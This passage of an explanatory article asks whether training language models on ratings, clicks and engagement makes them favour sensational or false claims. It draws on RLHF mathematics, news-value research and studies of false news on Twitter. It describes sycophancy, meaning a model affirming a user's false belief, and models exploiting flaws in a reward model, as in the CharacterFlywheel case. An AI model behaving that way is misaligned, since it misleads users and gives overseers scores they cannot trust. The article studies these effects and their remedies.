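# Rewarding engaging answers and the pull toward sensational or false claims

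## The question and the terms it needs

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in a vast body of text. They then adjust it using feedback on its answers. Much of that feedback measures people's reactions, such as which of two answers they prefer, whether they press a thumbs-up button, whether they keep talking and whether they change their minds. A *training signal* is any measurement that developers use to decide which of a model's outputs to make more likely. People's reactions depend on more than whether an answer is true, so training on them might make a model's answers less accurate. *Accuracy* here means how far the claims in an answer are true, or how far the source at hand supports them. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy happens, how large it is and under what conditions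 it occurs.

A user might ask how good a goldfish's memory is. An accurate but dull answer is that goldfish remember things for weeks, months or even years. An accurate and vivid answer is that they remember well enough to drive. Smithsonian magazine's *Watch This Goldfish Drive an Aquarium on Wheels* describes how researchers in Israel trained six goldfish to steer a wheeled tank across dry land to a coloured target. The fish still found the target when the researchers moved the starting point and added decoys. A vivid but false answer is that a goldfish remembers for three seconds, so every lap of the bowl is a new world. Culum Brown, who studies fish cognition, says in Live Science's *Do goldfish really have a 3-second memory?* that versions of this myth turn up all over the world, although scientists have known it is false since the 1950s and 60s.

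The myth and the driving fish are both *sensational claims*, meaning claims framed or chosen for shock, novelty or emotion. Such a claim can be true, exaggerated or false. Which of the three answers training would favor depends on what the developers measure and how they use the measurement to change the model.

### How preference training works

*Preference training* moves a model toward the answers that people, or a model of their preferences, choose or rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training procedure that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

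Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and sample two or more answers to each of many prompts. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. People compare the answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second language model that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single score, its prediction of how people would judge that answer. The usual fitting method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

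P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of one point means that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In the last stage, the language model generates answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

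No step in this procedure checks facts. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Truth affects the choice only as far as raters notice it and care about it. In Lambert's example of a task with no right answer, ChatGPT and Claude each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One has the line "Three seconds of memory, they say", and a rater who prefers that poem for its rhythm also slightly rewards the myth about goldfish memory.

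RLHF is now only one part of the later training. Developers also train models on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result. If the checker works, a wrong answer gets no reward, but few questions about goldfish can be checked this way.

### What developers measure

The classic signal is a rating. People compare two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", score a single answer from one to five, or press thumbs up or down. A rater with time to look things up would rank both accurate goldfish answers above the myth, but a hurried rater who grew up with the myth might well rank it first.

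An *engagement signal* measures what people do with an answer, such as clicking, replying, sharing or coming back. Lambert lists time on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question among the possible proxies, but each is ambiguous. A user who repeats a question may be fascinated or may have got a useless reply. The dull goldfish answer probably scores badly on these signals because it gives the user what they came for, which ends the conversation.

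A persuasion score measures how much an answer changes what someone believes or chooses. The myth does not necessarily score higher. If someone already believes in the three-second memory, repeating the myth would not change their belief, while the accurate answers could change it a lot.

Developers can also ask people directly whether an answer is interesting. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) did this for a Google dialogue model. Raters marked a response as interesting if it would probably "catch someone's attention" or "arouse their curiosity", or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. At least three of five raters had to agree, and a response could count as interesting only if it also made sense and was specific to the conversation. The team explicitly distinguished being interesting from drawing a user into more conversation, whereas engagement signals mix the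 two.

They also scored factual support separately, and one of their transcripts shows why. The model's first draft told a user that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. After a search, the model instead said that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. Both claims are interesting in the same way, so a rating of interest alone gives little reason to prefer the true one.

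Ratings of interest are also noisy. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) describes interest as especially subjective and harder to calibrate across raters than repetition or making sense. In its head-to-head comparisons, raters rated chatbots that used rarer words as more interesting than a baseline, so a model can score higher on interest through word choice alone.

These signals can rank the same texts differently. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked each by votes against other answers to the same question. Highly voted answers tended to be more emotional and more strikingly phrased, with slightly less explicit reasoning. When the team asked language models to write for higher engagement, the models instead added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. A predictor trained on the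 models' answers could not rank the real ones (correlation −0.07). Yet when 100 people compared the models' answers with matched real ones, they chose the models' answers 60% of the time as the ones they would like or endorse. The study measured logic, emotion and expression but not truth, so it cannot settle whether votes favour falsehood, though it does give a reason to distrust any argument that treats "what people like" as one quantity.

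### What reward does to the odds of a false answer

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and a language model that chases its scores without limit will find its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p0(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, p(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Training then looks for the p that maximises

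(average of r under p) − β × KL(p, p0)

The KL divergence, KL(p, p0), is the average of log(p(y)/p0(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. A large β keeps the trained model close to its start, and a small β lets it pursue reward. The best solution is

p(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, is short. Call the right-hand side q(y). Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p, q). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at its best, zero, when p equals q.

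Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as updating on evidence, with the starting model as the prior belief. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise describes the result as the starting model "updated to account for the reward". In this idealised picture, training only reweights answers that the model could already give, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

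The consequence for truth takes one more step. Sort the possible answers into true and false. The probability of a false answer after training is its probability before training, times the average of exp(r/β) over the false answers, divided by Z. The same holds for true answers. Dividing one by the other cancels Z:

odds of falsehood after = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) over false answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over true answers)

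Both averages weight answers by how likely the starting model was to give them. Optimizing for the reward makes false answers more common only if their average is higher than that of true answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an equivalent condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Their β is the inverse of the one used here.

The share of false answers after training can depend heavily on the details of the reward. As an invented example, suppose the starting model gives the dull truth about goldfish 60% of the time, the true story of the driving fish 20% and the myth 20%. The table gives the share of false answers under three reward schemes. In the first, both vivid answers score 1 and the dull one scores 0. In the second, the driving fish scores 1.2 instead, because some raters value its accuracy. In the third, both true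 answers score 1 and the myth scores 0.

| Strength of penalty | Vividness only | Vividness, small bonus for accuracy | Truth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 32% | 30% | 8% |
| β = 0.5 | 42% | 35% | 3% |
| β = 0.1 | 50% | 12% | under 1% |

The vividness-only reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so the driving fish and the myth get the same score. The share of false answers still rises with training, because every false answer in the starting mix is vivid and only a quarter of the true ones are. A small bonus for accuracy helps very little under light training but a great deal under heavy training.

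Heavy training can also reverse the direction of the change. With a large β (light training), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the direction depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward. With a small β (heavy training), the highest scores dominate. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare falsehoods with very high scores can then raise the rate of falsehood, even where false answers score worse on average. If the starting model almost always gives the right answer, there is little falsehood for the reward to amplify. Real training only approximates the formula, so the formula is better at predicting the direction of the change than its size.

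Interest and accuracy can therefore be related in three ways. They conflict when the most interesting answers available are disproportionately false, as in the vividness-only column. They are unrelated when interest comes from something equally common in true and false answers, such as unusual wording. They support each other when the truth is surprising. For example, a reader who has long believed that goldfish have a three-second memory may be most interested to learn that they remember for months.

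### Three links to test

An audience's tastes can make a model less accurate only if three things are true. The audience must prefer false or sensational claims to the accurate alternatives. The training signal must reflect that preference. Training on that signal must then lead the model to make such claims more often.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. People may share claims they doubt, which would show up in a count of shares but not in answers to a question about belief. Raters who have a search engine and instructions to check facts may mark down an answer they would have forwarded to a friend. Training may not make a falsehood more common if there is a strong penalty or if the starting model hardly ever produces it.

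Training can also exploit flaws in the reward model instead of the audience's taste. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model tuned for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In its twelfth version, the reward model's preference rate for the new answers jumped to 70.7% while real engagement fell. The developers attributed this to overfitting to the reward model and afterwards aimed to keep the rate below 65%. If a model overfitted in this way also produced more false claims, it would be wrong to blame users' appetite for them.

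Comparing a model's accuracy before and after training measures the change but doesn't identify its cause. *KARMA* (2026) trained six language models on a reward derived from karma, the votes that social media users give one another, and then ran TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The "benign" version lowered all six models' scores, while the "toxic" version lowered three and raised three. The paper suggests that social media data rewards misconceptions, but it also names catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training, as a possible cause. Two of the models that improved, one with 70 million parameters and the other with a billion, finished at −5.435 and −5.436, which looks more like a collapse into similar output than an improvement in honesty. Showing that the engagement reward lowered the scores would require a comparison with models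 given the same amount of training on an unrelated reward.

### Sensationalism and sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly, as affirming a user's stated or implied position even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. Human raters sometimes reward sycophancy, so it can increase through the same mechanism as sensationalism. It appeals to users' attachment to their own views rather than to the curiosity or alarm that sensational claims provoke.

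A model that repeats the goldfish myth can be sycophantic or sensational, depending on the context. If a user writes "goldfish forget everything after three seconds, right?" and the model answers "right", the reply is sycophantic but not exciting. If a user with no opinion asks about goldfish and the model offers the three-second memory as an amazing fact, the reply is sensational but doesn't flatter the user. One way to tell them apart is to change the opinion in the prompt while keeping the question the same, because only a sycophantic answer changes with the opinion. The two can even conflict, since a startling claim often contradicts what the user believed.

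The difference also affects the remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. This penalty would lower the score of "right" but not of the amazing fact, because the user who heard the fact had expressed no belief to agree with.

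## News values: what editors and readers select, 1965 to 2023

Newspapers chose and worded stories to hold an audience's attention long before developers trained language models on people's reactions. *News values* are the features, such as conflict, surprise or bad news, that make editors likely to cover an event. Researchers have mostly studied them by looking at what newspapers print and, more recently, what readers click on.

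### The twelve factors

Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, asked how events become news. They compared the world to a huge set of radio stations broadcasting at once, and the journalist to someone turning the dial. They used simple reasoning about perception to derive eight features that should make a signal easier to notice in any culture. They added four more (the last four in the table) that they thought mattered at least in the West.

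| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if |
|---|---|
| Frequency | it unfolds between one issue and the next, as a murder does |
| Threshold | it is large or intense enough |
| Unambiguity | it has one clear meaning |
| Meaningfulness | it is culturally close or affects the reader |
| Consonance | it fits what people expect or want |
| Unexpectedness | it is rare or unpredictable |
| Continuity | the subject is already in the news |
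| Composition | it balances the other stories on the page |
| Elite nations | it involves a powerful country |
| Elite people | it involves powerful or famous people |
| Persons | it looks like the work of particular individuals |
| Negativity | its consequences are bad |

Galtung and Ruge treated unexpectedness as compatible with consonance because they had in mind surprises of a familiar kind. In their example, a coup in Latin America makes news because readers expect coups there. Of their news values, consonance has the most direct bearing on truth. They suggested that any story of sexual extremism from Sweden would seem credible enough to pass editors' filters, while statistics pointing the other way might look like propaganda.

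They proposed scoring each event from 0 to 12, one point per factor. Under their additivity hypothesis, a higher total makes an event more likely to become news. Under their complementarity hypothesis, an event that scores low on one factor must score high on another to become news. If six points were enough to become news, an event could reach exactly six in 924 ways, which they thought helped explain why the public doesn't notice the factors at work.

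Complementarity can mislead readers even when every story is accurate. Suppose that half of all events are bad and half happen nearby, with no connection between the two, and that a newspaper prints every event that is bad, nearby or both. Then all the distant events it prints are bad, but only half of the nearby ones are. A regular reader would conclude that things mostly go wrong in distant countries, although bad events are equally common everywhere.

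Galtung and Ruge tested some of these combinations on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. As predicted, ordinary people appeared in more negative contexts than leaders in 23 of 27 comparisons. The cuttings neither confirmed nor refuted the prediction that more distant nations get more negative news.

### How a report can drift from the facts

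The theory makes three claims about how news of an event reaches readers. Events with more of the twelve features are more likely to become news (*selection*). Once someone has selected an event, they accentuate whatever made it newsworthy (*distortion*). Both processes repeat at every step between the event and the reader (*replication*), which might include a reporter, several news agency offices, an editor and a layout desk. Readers also select and distort when they pass a story on.

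Galtung and Ruge's appendix lists an event that can illustrate this. On 1 July 1960 the Cuban government confiscated refineries belonging to Esso and Shell because the refineries had refused to process Soviet crude oil. The steps that follow are invented:

1. A correspondent reports that Cuba has confiscated the refineries after they refused Soviet oil.
2. An agency editor who is short of space keeps the confiscation, which is the more dramatic half, and cuts the refusal.
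3. A newspaper's foreign desk wants a person and a link to the Cold War, and writes that Castro has seized Western refineries.
4. The headline writer shortens this to "Castro strikes at the West".
5. A reader tells a colleague that Castro has started taking foreign companies' property for no reason.

Only the last statement is plainly false, and the reader who makes it believes it. Everyone earlier in the chain could defend what they wrote. The error comes from one missing detail, and details are easily lost when many people pass a story on. If each of seven people kept the refusal nine times out of ten, it would reach the reader less than half the time.

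Galtung and Ruge could not test the distortion hypothesis because they had no independent record of events to compare with the cuttings. Experiments on retelling give it some support. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, an article on storytelling in science communication, describes one in which people passed stories along a chain. They recalled more from stories about negative events, and stories with ambiguous events became negative as they were retold. Journalists can check their notes or call the source, so the drift may be smaller in a careful newsroom.

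### Two recounts in British newspapers

Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What is news?*, looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 lead stories from the news pages of the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph in March 1999. Unambiguity was the most common, appearing in 589 stories, followed by elite people in 588. Just over a third of the stories (454) referred to something negative, and only 276 were unexpected.

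They then revised the list, dropping frequency and unambiguity because a journalist can supply both by choosing the right angle. Threshold became magnitude, and unexpectedness became surprise. They split elite people into the powerful and the merely famous, because the old category did not distinguish the President of the USA from the Spice Girls. They also added good news, the newspaper's own agenda and entertainment, such as a page in The Sun on how the government's Budget would affect the characters in the soap opera Coronation Street.

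Harcup and O'Neill (2016) updated their study in a second *What is news?*. They coded 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014 for news values, and applied the same list of values to 25 of the year's most popular news stories on social media, ten from Facebook and fifteen from Twitter. A story could have several values.

| News value | Newspaper lead stories | Most popular on social media |
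|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 62% | 56% |
| Surprise | 49% | 64% |
| Entertainment | 47% | 68% |
| The power elite | 30% | 12% |
| Good news | 19% | 20% |

The most popular story on Facebook showed pictures of icicles. With only 25 stories, each one is worth four percentage points, so the small difference in bad news means little. The gaps for entertainment and the power elite are larger, and suggest that people share lighter material than editors put at the top of a page. Some people also share a story to show that they disapprove of it.

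The new list had fifteen values, including conflict, drama, exclusivity and strong pictures or sound. It also included *shareability*, which covers stories that journalists think "likely to generate sharing and comments". Unlike the other values, shareability is a forecast of the audience's response, much like a reward model's score. An editor can forecast shares well without knowing why people share a story or whether it is true.

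None of these counts includes the stories that editors rejected. If 62% of lead stories are bad news, editors may prefer bad news, or 62% of the stories that reached them may have been bad news. *International News* (1974) similarly argued that most tests of Galtung and Ruge's theory neglected data from outside the media and that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. Complementarity makes the theory harder to disprove, because when a published story lacks one factor, a researcher can usually find another to explain why it appeared.

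Some of the factors can also come from the reporting rather than the event. Harcup and O'Neill found clear-cut stories about highly ambiguous subjects, such as NATO's bombing of Serbia. The Daily Mail presented Britain's new minimum wage as bad news for both employers and employees, although others could have presented it as good news for either. This weakens the factors as an explanation of why editors choose an event, but the distortion hypothesis predicts it. To find out how much presentation matters to readers, researchers need to compare versions of the same story.

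### What readers click on

The American website Upworthy ran thousands of such comparisons. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story, chose the most promising and showed them to visitors at random. For a story about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage, one headline said the Supreme Court had made millions of people "Very, Very Happy". Another predicted that people would one day be "Embarrassed As Hell It Even Existed".

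Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed these experiments in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. The full dataset had 22,743 trials, with about 105,000 headline variations and more than 370 million impressions (an impression is one showing of a headline to one visitor). Removing trials that did not vary the headline left 12,448 trials, with 53,699 headlines, 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks. The researchers counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared headlines within each trial, adjusting for length and complexity.

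In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 impressions. The effect is small, but a site choosing among headlines thousands of times would gain from it. Per standard deviation, headline length had more than twice the effect of negativity.

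The effect also depended on the emotion. Words linked to sadness raised the click rate and words linked to joy lowered it, as the researchers had predicted. They had also expected fear and anger to attract clicks, but words linked to fear lowered the click rate and the result for anger was inconclusive. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private.

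There are good reasons to trust the basic result. The researchers fixed their hypotheses before they received the main part of the data. According to *A new take on an old adage*, published by LMU, the Munich university where one of them works, two teams independently submitted papers on the same dataset in the same week, with almost identical results, before they began working together. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, later reported that 22% of its experiments might not have assigned headlines properly at random, probably because of a server cache fault. When Robertson's team left those experiments out, the findings were nearly identical.

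The causal claim is limited because Upworthy randomised which headline a visitor saw, not the words in each headline. A negative headline may also have been more specific or better written than its rivals, and statistical adjustment accounts only for differences the researchers measured.

The study measured the tone of headlines and the clicks they received, not whether they were true. One headline about same-sex marriage expressed happiness and the other embarrassment, but both described the same ruling, and one could attract more clicks without either being false. In some cases the gloomier headline will be more accurate.

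Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) recorded people's heart rate and skin conductance during news stories in several countries. Negative stories produced stronger reactions on average, but the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* notes that some countries showed no statistically significant bias and that individuals differed greatly. FORRT's *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one preregistered replication from 2024, which found "suggestive evidence" that negative news raises skin conductance. A stronger bodily reaction also doesn't mean that someone wants more negative news. A model trained on the average response would learn a bias that many of its users do not share.

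### Language models as news editors

Developers can prompt a language model to apply editors' news values. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) uses a prompt to pick out promising leads for journalists by timeliness, impact, controversy and general audience appeal. This doesn't show which stories a model would favour without those criteria.

Summaries offer a better test of distortion, because researchers can compare each one with its source. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the tools built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. The summaries were mostly calmer than the articles, whereas they should have been more negative if the tools behaved like the links in Galtung and Ruge's chain.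 About 35% of negative articles received a more neutral summary, while 9% of neutral articles received a more negative one. The tools toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 2% of the others. For fear, the figures were 21% and 12%. The summaries also contained less clickbait.

The same audit shows that a model's summary can be calm in tone and still inaccurate. In the average summary, the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that couldn't be confirmed from the article. Most of the errors came from loose wording or added background, and few were complete inventions.

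The summarising tools were meant to condense articles, and the results might differ for tools meant to attract readers. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) used 13,508 New York Times articles to study the effects of having a language model rewrite news to be more engaging. A simple request for engagement could also shift an article's political slant, because features such as structure, flow and tone affect both. The researchers then trained a model to make articles more engaging while controlling their slant. They studied polarisation, not factual errors, but the side effect is a warning for accuracy too, because an instruction to change one property of a text can unintentionally change another.

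### From emphasis to falsehood

Galtung and Ruge predicted that a newspaper seeking mass circulation will probably accentuate selection and distortion at every step, as each person in the chain anticipates the next person's reaction. Training a model on audience response is similar, except that clicks or ratings measure the reaction, so nobody has to guess it. If this training rewards the same features that newspapers select for, the theory predicts answers with more surprise, clearer villains and fewer qualifications.

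The choice of measurement can change which stories succeed. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) recounts how Facebook began to measure the time people spent on a story after clicking. From November 2013, Facebook gave less prominence to stories that readers quickly left, and Upworthy's business collapsed. Upworthy's headlines still aroused curiosity, but Facebook was now also measuring whether the stories disappointed readers, though still not whether they were true.

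News values predict which events people select and what they emphasise, and accurate reports can satisfy them. Emphasis becomes falsehood when it leaves out a fact that the reader needs, as in the Cuban example, and it can also become falsehood through escalation. Galtung and Ruge suggested in a footnote that the more dramatic the news already is, the more the media must exaggerate to capture new interest, so exaggeration should be greatest where it seems least necessary.

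Someone who invents a story can add as many newsworthy features as they like, without being limited to what happened, as the New York Sun did in its 1835 reports of life on the moon. False claims might therefore be more surprising or more negative on average than true ones, just as the goldfish myth was more vivid than the average true answer. None of the research on news values tested this, because none of it sorted stories by whether they were true.

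## Whether false stories spread faster, 2018 onward

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) used verdicts from fact-checking websites to compare how true and false stories spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They reported that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than the truth in every category of news they examined. A later reanalysis attributed most of these differences to just one of them, and critics dispute how far the finding applies beyond the kind of story that fact-checkers investigate.

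### How the researchers traced rumours

The team collected investigations from six fact-checking sites, including Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, and recorded each verdict as true, false or mixed. The sites agreed with one another 95 to 98% of the time. The researchers then searched Twitter for English-language replies that linked to one of the sites, found the tweet each reply answered, and gathered all of that tweet's retweets. They counted any factual claim as news, whoever made it, so the sample includes hoaxes and urban legends as well as newspaper reports.

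Their unit was the *cascade*, an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it. If ten people independently tweet the same claim and nobody retweets them, the claim has ten cascades of size one. The full dataset had about 126,000 cascades, in which some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times.

They measured each cascade in four ways. *Size* is the number of people involved. *Depth* is the number of retweet steps from the original tweet to the most distant one. *Maximum breadth* is the largest number of people at any single depth. *Structural virality* is the average number of steps between two people in the cascade, which is low when everyone retweets the same source and high when a story passes from person to person. The table shows three invented cascades in which six people post the goldfish myth.

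| Who retweets whom | Size | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people retweet the original | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Three retweet the original, and two more retweet one of those three | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.93 |
| Each person retweets the one before | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.33 |

### What they found

Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth, after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. The truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten successive retweets. Retweet cascades of true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false-story cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False political news spread furthest.

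On average, people who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than people who spread true news, so these differences did not explain the gap. Automated accounts did not explain it either. The team removed them before the main analysis, and adding them back sped up true and false news about equally.

The most striking numbers come from unusual cascades. The truth rarely reached 1,000 people, so the comparison of speed at 1,500 people rests on the few true cascades that got that far. Typical cascades differed much less. *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022) gives an average of about 60 tweets per cascade, with false rumours only slightly above true ones. The Guardian headline's claim that "Lies spread six times faster" is therefore a poor description of the ordinary false tweet.

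Counting by cascade can also hide a story's total reach. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. A true story that thousands of people post independently, perhaps after seeing it on television, will appear as thousands of small cascades even if it reaches more people than any hoax. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, by Friggeri and colleagues, found more shares per rumour for true rumours and little difference in depth. They considered it inconclusive because it was smaller, ended before false news grew after 2013, and counted shares, which don't necessarily indicate deeper or faster spread. These reasons justify caution about depth and speed, but shares per rumour are closer to what an engagement signal would record.

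### The novelty hypothesis

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false news spreads because it is new to people. New information can help with decisions, and passing it on makes someone look well informed. They tested part of this idea as follows:

1. They picked about 5,000 users at random from those who had spread true or false rumours.
2. They sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users had been exposed to in the 60 days before retweeting a rumour.
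3. They trained a topic model on 10 million English-language tweets. A topic model learns which words tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of topics, 200 in this case.
4. They measured the distance between the topic mixture of each rumour and those of the earlier tweets. A larger distance meant a more novel rumour.

One of their three distance measures was the KL divergence, which is also used to keep a language model close to its starting point during preference training. As an invented example, suppose a user's feed is 50% sport, 45% politics and 5% animals. A rumour that is 90% about politics and 5% about each of the other two topics has a KL divergence of 0.51 from that feed. One that is 90% about animals and 5% about each of the others has a divergence of 2.38, so it counts as far more novel.

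False rumours scored as more novel than true ones on all three measures. On the measure with the clearest difference, the share of false rumours above a certain level of novelty was 46 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

This is a large gap, but the test measures how unfamiliar a subject is, not how surprising a claim is. "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds" and "goldfish remember things for months" would have nearly the same topic mixture, and so nearly the same novelty score, even though the first is false and the second would surprise more people. The result shows that false rumours were about subjects further from what users had recently seen. It leaves open whether a false claim is more surprising than a true one on the same subject.

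To test whether people found the rumours novel, the team counted emotional words in the replies, using a dictionary that links words to eight emotions, including surprise, fear, disgust and trust. Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust. Replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust, though these differences were smaller. *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* also reports more surprise for false rumours (0.145 against 0.129), but practically the same amount of negative emotion (0.521 for both). This is some evidence against the idea that false rumours spread widely simply because they are more negative.

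Replies are an unreliable measure of what attracted people to a story, because those who reply are not necessarily those who retweet, and someone who writes "what? that can't be right" may be expressing doubt. Vosoughi and colleagues also wrote that they could not claim novelty causes retweets, or that it is the only reason people retweet false news more often. They found that false news was more novel and that people were more likely to share novel information, but a third feature, such as a shocking subject, could produce both patterns.

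### Comparing cascades of the same size

A cascade's depth and breadth depend partly on its size, so if false cascades are larger, they will usually be deeper and broader too. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) used the same Twitter data to test how much of the difference came from size alone. When they paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false one of the same size, the structural differences almost disappeared.

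The method can detect differences in shape. When Juul and Ugander applied it to another set of cascades, which included videos, pictures, news and petitions, the differences between those types of content persisted at equal size. True and false news look alike at equal size because they apparently spread in much the same way.

Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion*, explains the result with a model of epidemics. Suppose that everyone who is spreading a story will eventually lose interest, and may first pass it to new people. Let R be the rate of passing it on divided by the rate of losing interest. The next event is then a new share with probability R/(1 + R) or a loss of interest with probability 1/(1 + R). A cascade that ends with s people must contain s − 1 shares and s losses of interest, so any particular history has probability

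(R/(1 + R))^(s−1) × (1/(1 + R))^s × C

where C depends on who did what in which order, but not on R. Every history that ends at size s has the same first two factors. They cancel when only cascades of that size are compared, leaving R with no effect on shape. A more infectious story is more likely to become large, but its large cascades look like anyone else's.

Small differences in how readily people share a story can produce huge differences in its reach. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who posts a true story prompts 0.5 retweets on average, and each person who posts a false one prompts 0.85, or 70% more. The average cascade then includes 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 people for the true story and 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 for the false one. Ten steps from the original tweet, the expected number of retweets is 1.7^10, or about 200, times as high for the false story. The same retweet advantage at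 every step can therefore explain a large gap at depth ten, even if false stories have no extra advantage in long chains.

Matching cascades by size makes their sizes equal, so it cannot show whether false ones are larger. In the unmatched data they are larger, and Juul and Ugander reproduced that result. Their work corrects only the claim that false news spreads in a distinctively deep or broad way.

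Size is also a more reliable measurement than depth. Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original poster, even when someone found the tweet through a friend's retweet. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains that researchers have to infer the path in between, and that the potential for error grows with the cascade. A mistake about who retweeted whom changes the measured depth but not the number of people who took part.

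Readers have often mistaken the reanalysis for a refutation. *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study* (Engber, 2022) recounts how a feature in the journal Science reported that the difference in speed and reach had vanished. Engber tweeted that the original study was wrong and got hundreds of likes and retweets before Science issued a correction. Juul told Engber that audiences draw the same false conclusion almost every time he presents the work.

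### Which stories fact-checkers choose

A more serious objection is that the sample consists of contested stories, because fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts. Snopes had no reason to check whether Prince Harry had married Meghan Markle, for example, although the wedding drew 29 million American viewers and millions of interactions on Facebook. The team's method of finding cascades narrowed the sample further, because it included a tweet only if someone had replied with a link to a fact-check. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the study's findings but disputes that a comparison of contested stories shows that falsehood spreads faster than truth on social media. Deb Roy, who co-wrote the study, also warned soon after publication that people were over-interpreting it.

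The way fact-checkers choose claims can make false stories appear to spread more widely than true ones even when they don't. Suppose there are 1,000 false claims and 1,000 true ones, and a tenth of each go viral. Fact-checkers investigate every viral false claim, because those do the most harm, and a tenth of the other false claims. That gives them 190 false claims, 100 of them viral. They investigate a true claim only if it sounds odd, whether or not it went viral. In their archive, 53% of false claims went viral, compared with 10% of true ones. The bias could also run the other way if fact-checkers confirmed only the most prominent true claims.

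Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016, discarded any rumours that a fact-checking organisation had already covered, and asked three undergraduates to investigate the rest. The students worked separately and agreed on 90% of 13,240 cascades. Among the cascades they agreed on, the false ones were larger, deeper, broader and faster, and the results were nearly identical to those in the main sample.

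This check makes it unlikely that the result came only from fact-checking organisations' choices of what to check. It does not extend the finding to news in general, because a program designed to detect rumours will mostly find claims that sound like rumours. It also covers only 2016, the year of a bitter American election. The best-supported conclusion is that among contested claims on Twitter, false ones got more retweets than true ones.

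### Other platforms and other measures

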